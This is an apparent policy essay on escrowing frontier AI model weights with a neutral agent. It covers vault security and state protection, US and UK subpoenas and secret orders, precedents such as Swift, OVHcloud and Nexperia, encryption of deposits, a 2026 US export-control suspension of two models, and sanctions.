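Some protections in the higher levels are hard for any private company to obtain, and vetting is the clearest example. Under the SL5 draft, employees would complete a disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances. For the most sensitive posts, investigators would interview applicants and their referees, and the company would repeat the screening every 13 months. But a company cannot search an intelligence agency's files for signs that an applicant works for a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether SL5 is possible without government involvement.

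An agent would also benefit from a government's secret intelligence. A government that intercepts a foreign service's messages may learn that the service has approached someone at the vault, which the agent might never discover alone. Private guards can deal with a burglar, but RAND's list of ways to steal weights also includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, and only a state could do much about a military takeover.

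States can also deter theft by threatening to retaliate. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields to rank possible improvements in AI security. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter foreign states from stealing or sabotaging AI as most important. Several of the paper's authors work for a company that sells security assessments, and they disclose that it could profit from some of the recommendations. This is a reason to be cautious about their support for more testing, but because no company can sell national deterrence, it is less of a reason to doubt that ranking.

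American proposals already assume this kind of partnership. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led RAND's work on the five levels, calls for a national effort to secure American AI systems. The version published by IFP, a Washington think tank, would have the White House coordinate the effort with the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others. Help from these agencies is mostly an advantage for an American developer, but it is a serious problem for an escrow agent that may one day have to give the weights to foreigners against Washington's wishes.

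#### The cost to neutrality

A state that protects the agent gains considerable power over it. If that state grants the employees' clearances, it can also withdraw them. Its officers will know the layout of the vault and the guards' routines, and they are unlikely to warn the agent about an operation by their own colleagues. RAND notes that its analysis mostly concerns theft by foreign states. It expects organisations to find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have used the state's power for operations at home.

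An American agent protected by the US government might be safe from every government except the US government, which is the one the beneficiary fears. Moving the vault to Britain would help a little, but Britain's close intelligence ties with the United States would worry many governments. The beneficiary could offer to guard the vault itself, though the developer would object that the beneficiary could then take the weights whenever it liked. An agent that refused help from all states would avoid these suspicions, but several foreign intelligence services might then be able to steal the weights.

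An escrow agent can arguably be neutral enough without being independent of every state. It needs a host country that has little to gain from cheating and a good chance of being caught if it tries. In 1981 Iran accepted an escrow account at the Bank of England even though Britain was a close ally of the United States. For weights, a third country that wanted a reputation as a safe place for other countries' valuables could provide the guards and vetting. If the agent stored only encrypted drives and the key were divided among holders elsewhere, the host could not use the weights it was guarding.

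The developer and the beneficiary could also monitor the host. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical inspections can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Both sides could station inspectors at the vault, put their own seals on the drives and keep separate records of everyone who enters. A host that tampered with the deposit would then have to deceive two governments' inspectors as well as the agent.

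This works better for storage than for testing, because testing requires someone to decrypt the weights. The same paper calls computing equipment that rival states all trust "a tall order". Gekker and colleagues rank a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among their top ten priorities. Such a module might eventually help, but companies still have to design and build it.

A suitable host may also be difficult to find. The countries with the best intelligence services tend to have the strongest interest in frontier AI, while a small neutral country may depend on one of them for warnings. The developer and the beneficiary would probably have to accept somewhat weaker protection to get a host they both trusted. Encryption and inspections make it harder for the host to copy the weights secretly, but they cannot force it to let the drives leave. If the host's government sided with the developer's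 home state, the guards protecting the deposit could stop the agent from delivering it.

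## Subpoenas, secret orders and seizure

A government with legal power over the escrow agent can obtain the weights without stealing them, by ordering the agent to hand over a copy. It can also forbid the agent to release the weights to the beneficiary. Compelled disclosure harms the developer, which can never recall the copy, but leaves the beneficiary's deposit in place. An order blocking release harms the beneficiary, because it can't get the weights when it needs the model.

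The US government can already demand a copy of an American developer's weights from the developer, so the greater risk to the beneficiary is a US order blocking their release from escrow. For the developer, the greater risk is that the agent will be ordered to disclose the weights to the government of another country where it is based, or to a rival company in a lawsuit. An agent like Escode, which has companies in both Britain and the United States, is exposed to all of these orders.

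### What American and British authorities can demand

The main powers differ in who can use them and in whether the developer and beneficiary would ever find out.

| Power | Who issues it | Can it be secret? | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US civil subpoena | A lawyer in a lawsuit | No, the other parties get notice | Ask the court to cancel or narrow it |
| US grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor, on the jury's behalf | Partly, and a court can sometimes silence the recipient | Ask the court to cancel it, or refuse and appeal against the contempt ruling |
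| US search warrant | A judge | Until officers arrive, and sometimes longer | Mostly after the search |
| Demand under the CLOUD Act | A judge, or a prosecutor for some records | Yes, if a court orders silence | Ask the court to cancel or change it |
| US foreign intelligence order | A special court, or senior officials under its supervision | Yes | Before the same court, largely in secret |
| US Defense Production Act order | The president or an agency acting for the president | Not usually, though details may be classified | Sue in federal court |
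| UK production order | A judge | The agent knows, but the depositor may not | Oppose the application or seek judicial review |
| UK Investigatory Powers Act warrant or notice | Usually a minister, with a judicial commissioner's approval | Yes | Complain to a special tribunal, or ask for a review of a notice |

#### The United States

A civil subpoena can come from a private company. If a rival accused the developer of stealing its methods, the rival's lawyers could demand the deposit from the escrow agent. Judges can protect trade secrets, and in software cases they often let experts examine source code on a secured computer instead of taking a copy. They would probably do something similar with weights.

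American subpoenas cover whatever the recipient has in its "possession, custody, or control", which can include material abroad. Steptoe's *Judge Hellerstein Rules That Spanish Bank With New York Branch Must Gather* describes a case in which creditors trying to collect a judgment sought information from the Spanish bank BBVA. The judge rejected the bank's argument that the court could not make it search beyond its New York branch.

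Government agencies can also issue subpoenas, and they need to go to court only if the recipient refuses. Court papers about a subpoena to Al Rajhi Bank, published by the Federal Judicial Center, set out the Supreme Court's undemanding test. The agency must have authority to investigate, its demand must not be too vague, and the information must be reasonably relevant.

A foreign law that forbids disclosure may not excuse an escrow agent from a US subpoena. In 2019 a US appeals court upheld contempt orders against three Chinese banks that had refused to produce records kept in China, which prosecutors wanted for an investigation into the financing of North Korea's nuclear weapons. According to Paul, Weiss' *D.C. Circuit Upholds Decision Requiring Three Chinese Banks to Produce Documents* (2019), the court decided that the investigation outweighed the breach of Chinese law. The National Law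 Review's *Opinion Allows DOJ Broad Access to Foreign Banks' Correspondent Account Records* puts the fines at $50,000 a day. At that rate, the fines would take several years to equal Escode's yearly revenue, but few private equity owners would accept them for even a month.

A search warrant is quicker, because officers with one can take the drives. An ordinary warrant applies only within the United States. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, however, companies that offer the public communications services, or computer storage and processing, must produce the data they control wherever they keep it. Escode's virtual vault might count as such a service, but a drive in a locked room probably would not. No court appears to have decided either point for an escrow agent, let alone one holding model weights.

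The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is also a poor fit for weights, although some of its wording comes close to covering them. The special court can authorise a secret physical search of property in the United States that is in transit to a foreign power, which would include drives on their way to a beneficiary government. It can also order a "physical storage facility" to release certain records about a foreign power, but whether a deposit would count as a "record" is untested. In either case the government must be seeking foreign intelligence, and an American company's weights hardly count as that.

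Section 702 of the same Act, which expires unless Congress renews it, lets officials direct service providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. The agent's messages to a foreign beneficiary are communications, unlike weights stored in a vault, and could include a notice of release or even the key.

#### The United Kingdom

Police in England and Wales can ask a judge for a production order to obtain business material that a company holds in confidence, such as an escrow deposit. They generally have to show that the material is likely to be relevant evidence and of substantial value to their investigation. Model weights would be of little use in most investigations, but in a case about stolen weights the police might need the deposit for comparison.

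British investigators have less reach abroad than their American counterparts, at least under some laws. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that the Serious Fraud Office could not use its usual notice to make KBR, an American company with British subsidiaries but no business of its own in Britain, produce documents held overseas. Parliament has separately created overseas production orders, which depend on an agreement with the other country. Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* lists them alongside similar Canadian and European powers to show that the CLOUD Act is not unusual.

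The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is the more serious threat to secrecy. A warrant for "equipment interference" allows an intelligence service to get into a computer or other device to obtain communications or any other information. On its face, that includes stored weights. The warrant requires a ground such as national security and the approval of a judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge. Nobody has publicly tested whether copying a foreign company's AI model would meet those conditions.

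The Act also lets ministers order a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption it has applied. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest optional encryption for cloud storage from British customers after newspapers reported that it had received such an order. The Act defines an operator so broadly that a company with an online vault might qualify, though a company that only stores drives would have a better argument that it doesn't.

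### Whether the agent must warn anyone

Escrow agreements generally let the agent obey court orders. Iron Mountain's American forms require the firm to notify the developer and the beneficiary immediately of a subpoena or court order for the deposit, "unless prohibited by law". It is then up to the developer or the beneficiary to challenge the order. The firm may present its own position to the court, but it does not have to disobey the order.

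This works well for a civil subpoena, which the developer can contest with its own lawyers. It gives no protection against a secret order, because the exception covers such orders. The agent would then be the only party able to object, and the contract doesn't require it to spend any money on doing so.

A contract for weights could require the agent to contest, as far as the law allows, any order to hand over the deposit and any order to keep that demand secret. The developer and beneficiary would have to fund this in advance, since ordinary escrow fees would not cover much litigation against a government. Some technology companies regularly publish a statement that they have received no secret orders, and stop publishing it if one arrives. An agent that did the same might alert the parties, but a court could treat its silence as a forbidden disclosure.

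Published decisions on subpoenas for escrowed source code are hard to find. Litigants can usually get the code from the supplier, which knows far more about it than the agent does. And when an agent complies without objecting, there is no ruling to publish, so the scarcity of decisions is only weak evidence that such subpoenas are rare.

### Swift and the US Treasury

The best-documented example of a neutral company under this kind of pressure is Swift, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. It carried 2.5 billion messages in 2005, of which 1.6 billion were for Europe, according to the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006), written by the EU's data protection authorities. Swift stored every message for 124 days at two operating centres, one in the EU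 and one in the United States. The centres held identical copies so that banks could recover lost data and settle disputes.

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began sending administrative subpoenas to the American centre. Because of the copying, that centre also held messages between banks within Europe. Swift did not contest the subpoenas in court. It negotiated an arrangement to transfer large amounts of data to a US-owned "black box", which the Treasury then searched for links to terrorism. By November 2006 Swift had complied with 64 subpoenas.

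In 2002, Swift told the central banks that oversaw it about the transfers, but the public and most of its customers learned nothing. In an opinion adopted in February 2007, the EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, explains that the central banks thought the matter was outside their role. The European Central Bank and many of the others also believed their secrecy rules barred them from telling the responsible authorities. Swift's overseers had known about the transfers for some four years when newspapers revealed them in June 2006.

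#### How Europe responded

That September the Belgian Privacy Commission's *Summary of the opinion on the transfer of personal data* (2006) concluded that Swift had made substantial errors of judgement. It acknowledged that American and European law conflicted and that Swift had tried to obtain safeguards. But it said the company should have told the authorities at the start so that governments could find a solution. The Working Party then called the situation illegal and told Swift and the banks to correct it without delay.

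Swift objected that it had transferred nothing from Europe to the Treasury, since the disclosure "takes place entirely on US soil". It added in *Submits comprehensive legal rebuttal to Belgian Privacy Commission* that governments must draw the line between security and privacy. The Los Angeles Times' *Belgian Panel Finds SWIFT Deal With U.S. Violates EU Privacy Law* reports that Belgium's prime minister declined to take legal action to stop the transfers.

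In December 2008 the Belgian commission reached a much milder final decision. By Swift's own account (2008), the commission found that the company had been obliged to comply with lawful American subpoenas, had acted with care and had broken no Belgian data protection law. IAPP (2009), an association of privacy professionals, confirms that the commission closed the case. Between the two decisions, the Treasury had promised limits on its use of European data, and Swift had promised to rearrange its storage.

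A customer's lawsuit in the American courts also failed. A company called Amidax sued, claiming that Swift had given the government its entire database. The district court dismissed the case, *Amidax Trading Group v. S.W.I.F.T. SCRL*, finding that Amidax's own evidence undermined this claim and that it had not adequately alleged that its data was among the records handed over. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2011, according to Justia. A secret transfer is hard to challenge if the person suing must first show that it included their data.

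#### Moving the data

In January 2010 Swift opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped storing messages from its European zone in the United States. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2010) states that, as a result, a significant volume of the data the US Treasury used to receive was no longer available to it. The EU and the United States had signed an interim agreement to restore access, but the European Parliament rejected it in February and no data was transferred under it.

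The protection lasted seven months, until a new EU-US agreement came into force on 1 August 2010. *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, published by Swift, says that Swift's EU centre is now subject to legally binding requests for data. The agreement has safeguards that the original subpoenas lacked and does not cover payments made under the common European scheme for euro transfers, but Europe's governments decided how much data to hand over.

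Swift was in a stronger position than an escrow firm would be, because thousands of banks depended on it and the world's leading central banks oversaw it. It still complied, partly because it had a copy of all its data in the United States. An escrow agent that wanted to keep weights away from American subpoenas should have no copy there, not even a back-up, and should keep the deposit in a country whose government is willing to refuse American demands. A change of government or a new treaty could undo that protection, as the 2010 agreement did for Swift.

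Swift also had an easier choice in one respect, because it could obey the Treasury and still deliver its customers' messages. An agent ordered not to release the weights can't both obey the order and satisfy the beneficiary.

### How a subsidiary exposes deposits abroad

OVHcloud, a French cloud provider, has separate subsidiaries in different countries and presents this structure as protection against foreign orders. In April 2024 Canadian police obtained a production order for account data linked to four internet addresses on servers in France, Britain and Australia. The order named the French parent and its Canadian subsidiary, and covered customer details and technical records but not the content of messages.

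*What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critical account by a Canadian privacy lawyer, describes how the companies resisted. The Canadian subsidiary said it did not control the data. The French parent said it had no presence in Canada and that a French law prohibited disclosure. France offered to speed up a request under its legal assistance treaty with Canada, the usual route for evidence held abroad.

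An Ontario judge upheld the order against both companies. The judge found that the subsidiary had enough control over the data, partly because it had once helped the police with an address in Germany. The parent had a "virtual presence" in Canada because the group ran data centres there and its website presented it as one global business. The judge accepted that the French law applied but thought France was unlikely to enforce it.

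The lawyer's criticisms are persuasive. A subsidiary does not control its parent just because it passes on a request, and marketing language is poor evidence of who can open which files. He also warns that the ruling gives subsidiaries a reason to stop helping the police altogether. Geist (2026), writing about a later Canadian bill, still says that Canadian production orders have no force abroad. The law is unsettled, and the lawyer reported in December 2025 that OVH was appealing.

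OVHcloud (2026) announced on 31 July that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. It intends to fight the charges and says that France would process a treaty request within weeks.

Escode could face similar arguments. Its website advertises vaults in five countries under one name, and an American prosecutor might argue that the American company can obtain a deposit from the British one. Separate companies would help only if they worked separately, so the American staff should have no passwords or keys to a British deposit and no authority over it, and should never have fetched one as a favour. Even then, a court that followed the Ontario ruling might claim jurisdiction over the British company directly. It would have trouble enforcing its order in Britain, but it could fine the business in America.

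### Taking control of the firm

A government can also take control of an escrow company's decisions without seizing the deposit. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch economy minister took such control of Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. He feared that Nexperia's management was putting important technology and production in Europe at risk. He used the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that the government had never used in this way before.

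Under the order, the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future as a European business, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). Ordinary production could continue. The order could last up to a year, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*. Baker McKenzie's *Dutch Government Uses Rare Emergency Powers to Intervene in Chinese-Owned Nexperia* (2025) adds that the company could ask a court to review the order, but that the order would stay in force during the review.

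In a separate case, Nexperia board members asked the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that handles company disputes, to investigate the firm. The court suspended the chief executive and put all but one of the shares under an administrator. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the government neither made this decision nor was responsible for it.

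China responded by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which alarmed carmakers that needed the chips. The minister suspended his order on 19 November, and Taylor Wessing (2025) suggests that pressure from the car industry may have contributed. The court's measures stayed in force, and on 11 February 2026 it ordered a formal investigation and upheld the chief executive's suspension, according to *Court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia* (Dutch News, 2026). *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe, keeps interim controls in place* (Vimal, 2026) reports that an administrator kept control of most of the shares.

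A minister with the same power over an escrow agent could treat the release of weights as a company decision and block it, without claiming ownership of the model or changing the agent's contract. Nexperia's experience also suggests that a government on the losing side can push back if it controls something the other country needs. A beneficiary without such leverage could only pursue its court case, and its need for the model would grow in the meantime.

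#### British and American emergency powers

British ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 that allow property to be seized. They could do this only in an emergency, such as a terrorist threat of serious damage to the country's security. Parliament must approve the regulations quickly, and they lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. A dispute over foreign access to a model would not normally qualify as an emergency, though an attack using such a model might.

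The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept government contracts and perform them before others. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Using these powers to ban the release of a deposit would be a stretch, and the courts have not ruled on it. But the Act protects companies from liability for damages when they break a contract because of an order made under it, so if an agent obeyed such an order, the beneficiary might have nobody to sue. Most of the Act's powers are temporary, so the parties would also have to check whether Congress had renewed them.

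The original Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. The US government would therefore need another law to seize a vault. Requiring an export licence for release would be a far simpler way to keep the weights from a foreign government.

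### If the agent holds only encrypted files

An obvious defence is to give the agent encrypted files and keep the key elsewhere. The agent can then hand over everything it has without revealing the model. Courts can punish a company that refuses to obey an order, but they generally excuse one that can't comply, unless it made itself unable to comply in order to defy an order it had already received.

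Encryption does not protect the weights from a legal order if the agent can obtain the key. Under Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, the authorities can require a person who has a key to disclose it or decrypt the material, and can sometimes require secrecy. Refusal can mean up to two years in prison, or five in a national security case. American law is less settled. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone, but withdrew after getting into the phone another way, so the courts never finally decided whether Apple could be forced to help. An agent that already has the key is in a weaker position than Apple was, because it can comply without writing new software.

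Even if the agent normally has no key, a secret order might require it to keep a working copy of the weights after the next verification test. Having inspectors from both sides at the test would make it much harder for the agent to comply unnoticed.

Who holds the decryption key determines which government can obtain the weights by order. If the developer holds the only key, its home state can forbid it to hand the key over, leaving the beneficiary unable to decrypt the deposit. If the beneficiary holds the key, it needs only the encrypted files. A British beneficiary with a deposit in Manchester could perhaps obtain them through British courts or intelligence services before any release condition is met. Dividing the key among holders in several countries would reduce both risks.

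Encryption does not prevent a judge from forbidding the agent to release the deposit, or police from seizing the drive that holds it. Keeping the key separate from the files also gives a hostile government a second place to intervene, because the beneficiary needs both.

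## Export controls and sanctions

The US government could block a release of escrowed weights by requiring an export licence and then denying it. In June 2026 it imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models, and within hours every customer had lost access to both.

### The suspension of June 2026

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable was the public version, with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos went to fewer customers with some of those safeguards removed, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. US officials feared that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the full model to find and exploit unknown software flaws.

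The two sides gave different accounts of the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass the model's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a demonstration that found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass.

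Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Such letters notify a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Commerce had used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. This one covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic employees and others in the United States who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that government users in allied countries lost access without warning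 and had no remedy under their contracts.

On 26 June a second letter allowed Anthropic to release Mythos to "certain trusted partners", as Fortune (2026) reports. The exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and of those partners, but it did not cover Fable. Anthropic said the approved customers were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, so the exemption did not help foreign governments.

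Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks these commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

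The controls lasted 18 days. Under the terms of the Transport for London escrow agreement, a government that claimed its deposit on the first day could still have been arguing with the developer on day 18 over which expert should hear the dispute. The developer could then have defeated the claim by restoring the service. Standard escrow terms would therefore have been too slow to help, even if the agent had been free to release the weights.

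#### The legal grounds and the objections

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

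Lawyers doubted that these provisions could support such a broad order. The second provision concerns the military intelligence services of listed countries, but Commerce applied it to every foreign national, including those with no connection to these services. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter did not specify which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

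It was also new to treat a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item.

The strongest doubts concerned remote access. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to bring such use under export law, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could reply that a rival can train its own model on answers from Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation, so access to the answers amounts to access to the technology. The Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. An engineer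 can sometimes, with great effort, reconstruct source code from a compiled program, but the regulations do not treat showing someone the program as releasing its source code.

These objections would help an escrow beneficiary much less. They apply to people who query a model on the developer's servers, whereas an escrow agent would hand over the weights. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export control, and access to them is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. Commerce would therefore have a better case for stopping an escrow agent from releasing weights than it had for cutting off Anthropic's customers.

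#### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One customer, the Californian legal software company Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June because the order had cut off its developers in Canada, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. It claimed that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. It also argued that the model was protected as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some sanctions.

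*Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026) reports that Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order. The case apparently ended without a ruling on any of these questions, and Commerce can make the same arguments in a future case. A beneficiary government that sued would face a further obstacle, because the Act exempts decisions made under it from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. It would probably have to show that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the Constitution.

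### How export law treats a deposit

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration created an export control category, ECCN 4E091, specifically for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. The rule gave eighteen close allies preferential treatment. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and did not enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, though several later accounts describe it as rescinded from May 2025. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a new rule formally removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, along with a provision that extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

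An American developer could now probably deposit its weights with a firm in an allied country without a licence, unless the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring one. American export regulations cover US-origin items wherever they are, so they would still apply to the weights abroad and determine what the agent could do with them.

#### Re-export

If a developer sends weights from California to an escrow agent in Manchester, it exports them. If the agent then sends them to a ministry in Paris, that is a re-export under US law. If the agent instead sends them to a ministry in London, that is an "in-country transfer", because the weights stay in Britain but a new user receives them. The US Commerce Department can require a licence for any of these steps, and the letter to Anthropic covered all of them.

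This control does not expire or end with a change of owner. It would end if the developer published the weights for anyone to download, which would also make an escrow unnecessary.

#### Foreign staff

US law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country, and a similar rule applies abroad. If a British escrow agent let an Indian engineer work with controlled weights in Manchester, US law could treat this as exporting the weights to India, and the agent might need a licence for each such employee. If the agent instead chose its staff by nationality, it could face claims under Britain's Equality Act, which treats nationality as part of race.

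The rule on foreign staff matters most during verification, when engineers decrypt the weights and run them. A guard watching a locked cabinet learns nothing about the model, and BIS explained in 2016 that a theoretical chance of access is not a release. It is uncertain whether the rule covers weights. It applies to technology and source code but not to compiled programs, which weights resemble in that a machine produces them and people can't easily read them. If a court accepted that comparison, foreign engineers could test the weights without a licence, but sending the weights to another country would still be a re-export.

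#### Encrypted copies

Under section 734.18 of the regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if it is encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient. The encryption must meet a US government standard or be equally effective, and nobody may deliberately store the files in Russia or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A developer could therefore deposit an encrypted copy with an agent in Manchester without a licence, even if Commerce controlled the model, as long as the agent had no key.

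The exception does not cover the key. Under section 734.19, anyone who passes on a key or password knowing that it will release controlled technology needs the same permission as they would to send the technology itself. The developer can place the files abroad while relations are good, but the beneficiary will still need the US government's permission to read them.

Splitting the key among several holders may not preserve the exception, which applies only if no third party receives the means of decryption. One share of a key can't decrypt anything, but a developer that gave away enough shares to rebuild the key might lose the exception. The regulations don't mention split keys, so a developer would be wise to ask BIS for written advice first.

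### Three requests for release

Suppose a British escrow agent holds an American developer's weights in Manchester for another European government, under a contract governed by English law. The government requests the weights, the parties agree that a release condition has occurred, and the agent asks its lawyers whether it may deliver them.

| Situation | US rules | UK rules | May the agent release? |
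|---|---|---|---|
| The developer is bankrupt | Re-export rules apply, but an ally probably needs no licence | Export rules apply, but probably require no licence | Probably yes |
| Washington has imposed a licence requirement | Release without a licence is an offence | Nothing forbids release unless ministers intervene | Not under US law, but probably under UK law |
| The UK has sanctioned the beneficiary | US export rules apply, and US sanctions may too | Release is a crime without a government licence | No |
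| Only the US has sanctioned the beneficiary | Sanctions and export rules probably both forbid release | Nothing forbids release unless ministers intervene | Not under US law, but probably under UK law |

#### The developer is bankrupt

The agent first has to check the American rules, because sending the weights to the beneficiary is a re-export. Now that 4E091 is gone and no letter is in force, an allied government would probably not need a licence. The agent must still make sure the recipient is not on a restricted list and does not plan a forbidden use, such as developing chemical weapons. A bankrupt developer may have no export lawyers left to help.

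British law also treats sending technology abroad electronically as an export. Britain's control lists do not appear to name AI weights, but ministers can require a licence by telling an exporter that an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. Releasing weights to a friendly government for a civilian purpose would probably be lawful.

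The main danger is delay. The collapse of a frontier developer would be widely reported, and under Iron Mountain's American terms five weeks can pass before a formal dispute begins. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic took effect the day it arrived. Officials who didn't want the weights to go abroad would therefore have ample time to require a licence before the agent had to deliver them.

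#### Washington has imposed a licence requirement

Here the government claims its deposit because the developer has obeyed an American order to stop serving it. An is-informed letter binds the company that receives it, so on a strict reading, a letter addressed only to the developer might leave the agent free to release the weights. The agent could not safely rely on that reading. If the developer had to supply a key or an instruction, that step would need a licence, and the regulations forbid anyone from completing a transfer they know is part of a violation. Commerce could also send the agent a letter.

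The agent could apply for a licence and should normally get a decision within 90 days, but the department that had just cut off the beneficiary would be unlikely to approve the application.

None of this would make the release illegal in Britain. English courts do not generally excuse a company from a contract because foreign law forbids it to perform. The main exception, from the 1920 case *Ralli Brothers*, applies when the company has to perform in the country that forbids it. An agent that had to collect part of the key in New York might use that exception, but an agent with everything in Manchester probably could not. The beneficiary could therefore win damages in London if the agent refused the release, and American prosecutors could charge the agent if it went ahead.

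Most firms would rather pay damages than break US export law. A deliberate breach carries up to 20 years in prison, and the Commerce Department can issue a denial order that cuts a company off from American goods, software and technology. Such an order could put an escrow firm out of business, because many of its other customers have deposited American source code. The US government could also penalise Escode's American company directly.

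The central difficulty with using escrow to protect against a cut-off is that the same order that entitles a government to its deposit can also forbid the agent to deliver it. Better drafting doesn't solve this, because the more precisely a release condition describes a government-ordered cut-off, the more certain it is that the agent will be banned from releasing the deposit when the condition is met.

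#### The beneficiary is under sanctions

Export controls generally follow an item, while sanctions usually target a person, company or government. A beneficiary country could be an ally when it signs the agreement, but its army could later seize power and Britain could sanction the new leaders.

British sanctions regulations generally make it a crime to provide "economic resources" to a sanctioned person without a licence from the Treasury. The term covers any asset that someone could use to obtain money, goods or services. It would very likely include a model that could earn fees or replace a paid service, even if the courts never settle whether weights are property. An agent that refuses to release the weights in the reasonable belief that it is obeying the sanctions is also protected from a civil claim by the beneficiary.

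It can be hard to tell who is under sanctions, because Britain usually lists individuals and organisations rather than whole states. An asset freeze also covers bodies that a listed person owns or controls, and a ruler may in some sense control every ministry. In *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust* (2023), the Court of Appeal suggested, without having to decide the point, that President Putin might control Russia's central bank. A High Court judge soon took a narrower view in another case. An escrow agent that received a request from an unlisted ministry under a listed president would have good reason to wait for the Treasury's advice.

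If the United States alone had sanctioned the new leaders, British law would not stop the agent from releasing the weights. But the US Treasury can punish a foreign company that causes an American to break US sanctions, and an agent might do so by using an American cloud service or consulting a colleague in its New York office. American export rules would also apply to the weights.

Sanctions can also prevent the developer from getting its deposit back. US sanctions treat a future or conditional right as property, so they could freeze the government's right to receive the weights. An American agent might then need the Treasury's permission to return the drives to the developer, or even destroy them.

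### How other intermediaries have behaved

Private companies in finance have faced similar choices. Swift gave data to the US Treasury under subpoena, whereas sanctions require a company to stop serving a customer or refuse to return what it holds.

The largest case is Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments. It held about €190 billion for Russia's central bank after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Within days of the invasion, the European Union banned transactions involving the central bank's reserves, and Euroclear has withheld the assets from the central bank ever since. Cash from maturing bonds accumulated at Euroclear and earned interest, and in 2024 the EU began taking most of the resulting profits to help Ukraine.

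In December 2025 the EU made its freeze on the Russian central bank's assets open-ended, ending the need to renew it every six months. EU leaders also discussed using the assets to back a large loan to Ukraine, but could not agree. Euroclear's chief executive had publicly warned against such plans, and the Russian central bank sued the company in Moscow that month, but Euroclear did not release the assets. A custodian of weights in a country that had sanctioned the beneficiary would almost certainly refuse to release them too, and the weights would lose value every month they were held.

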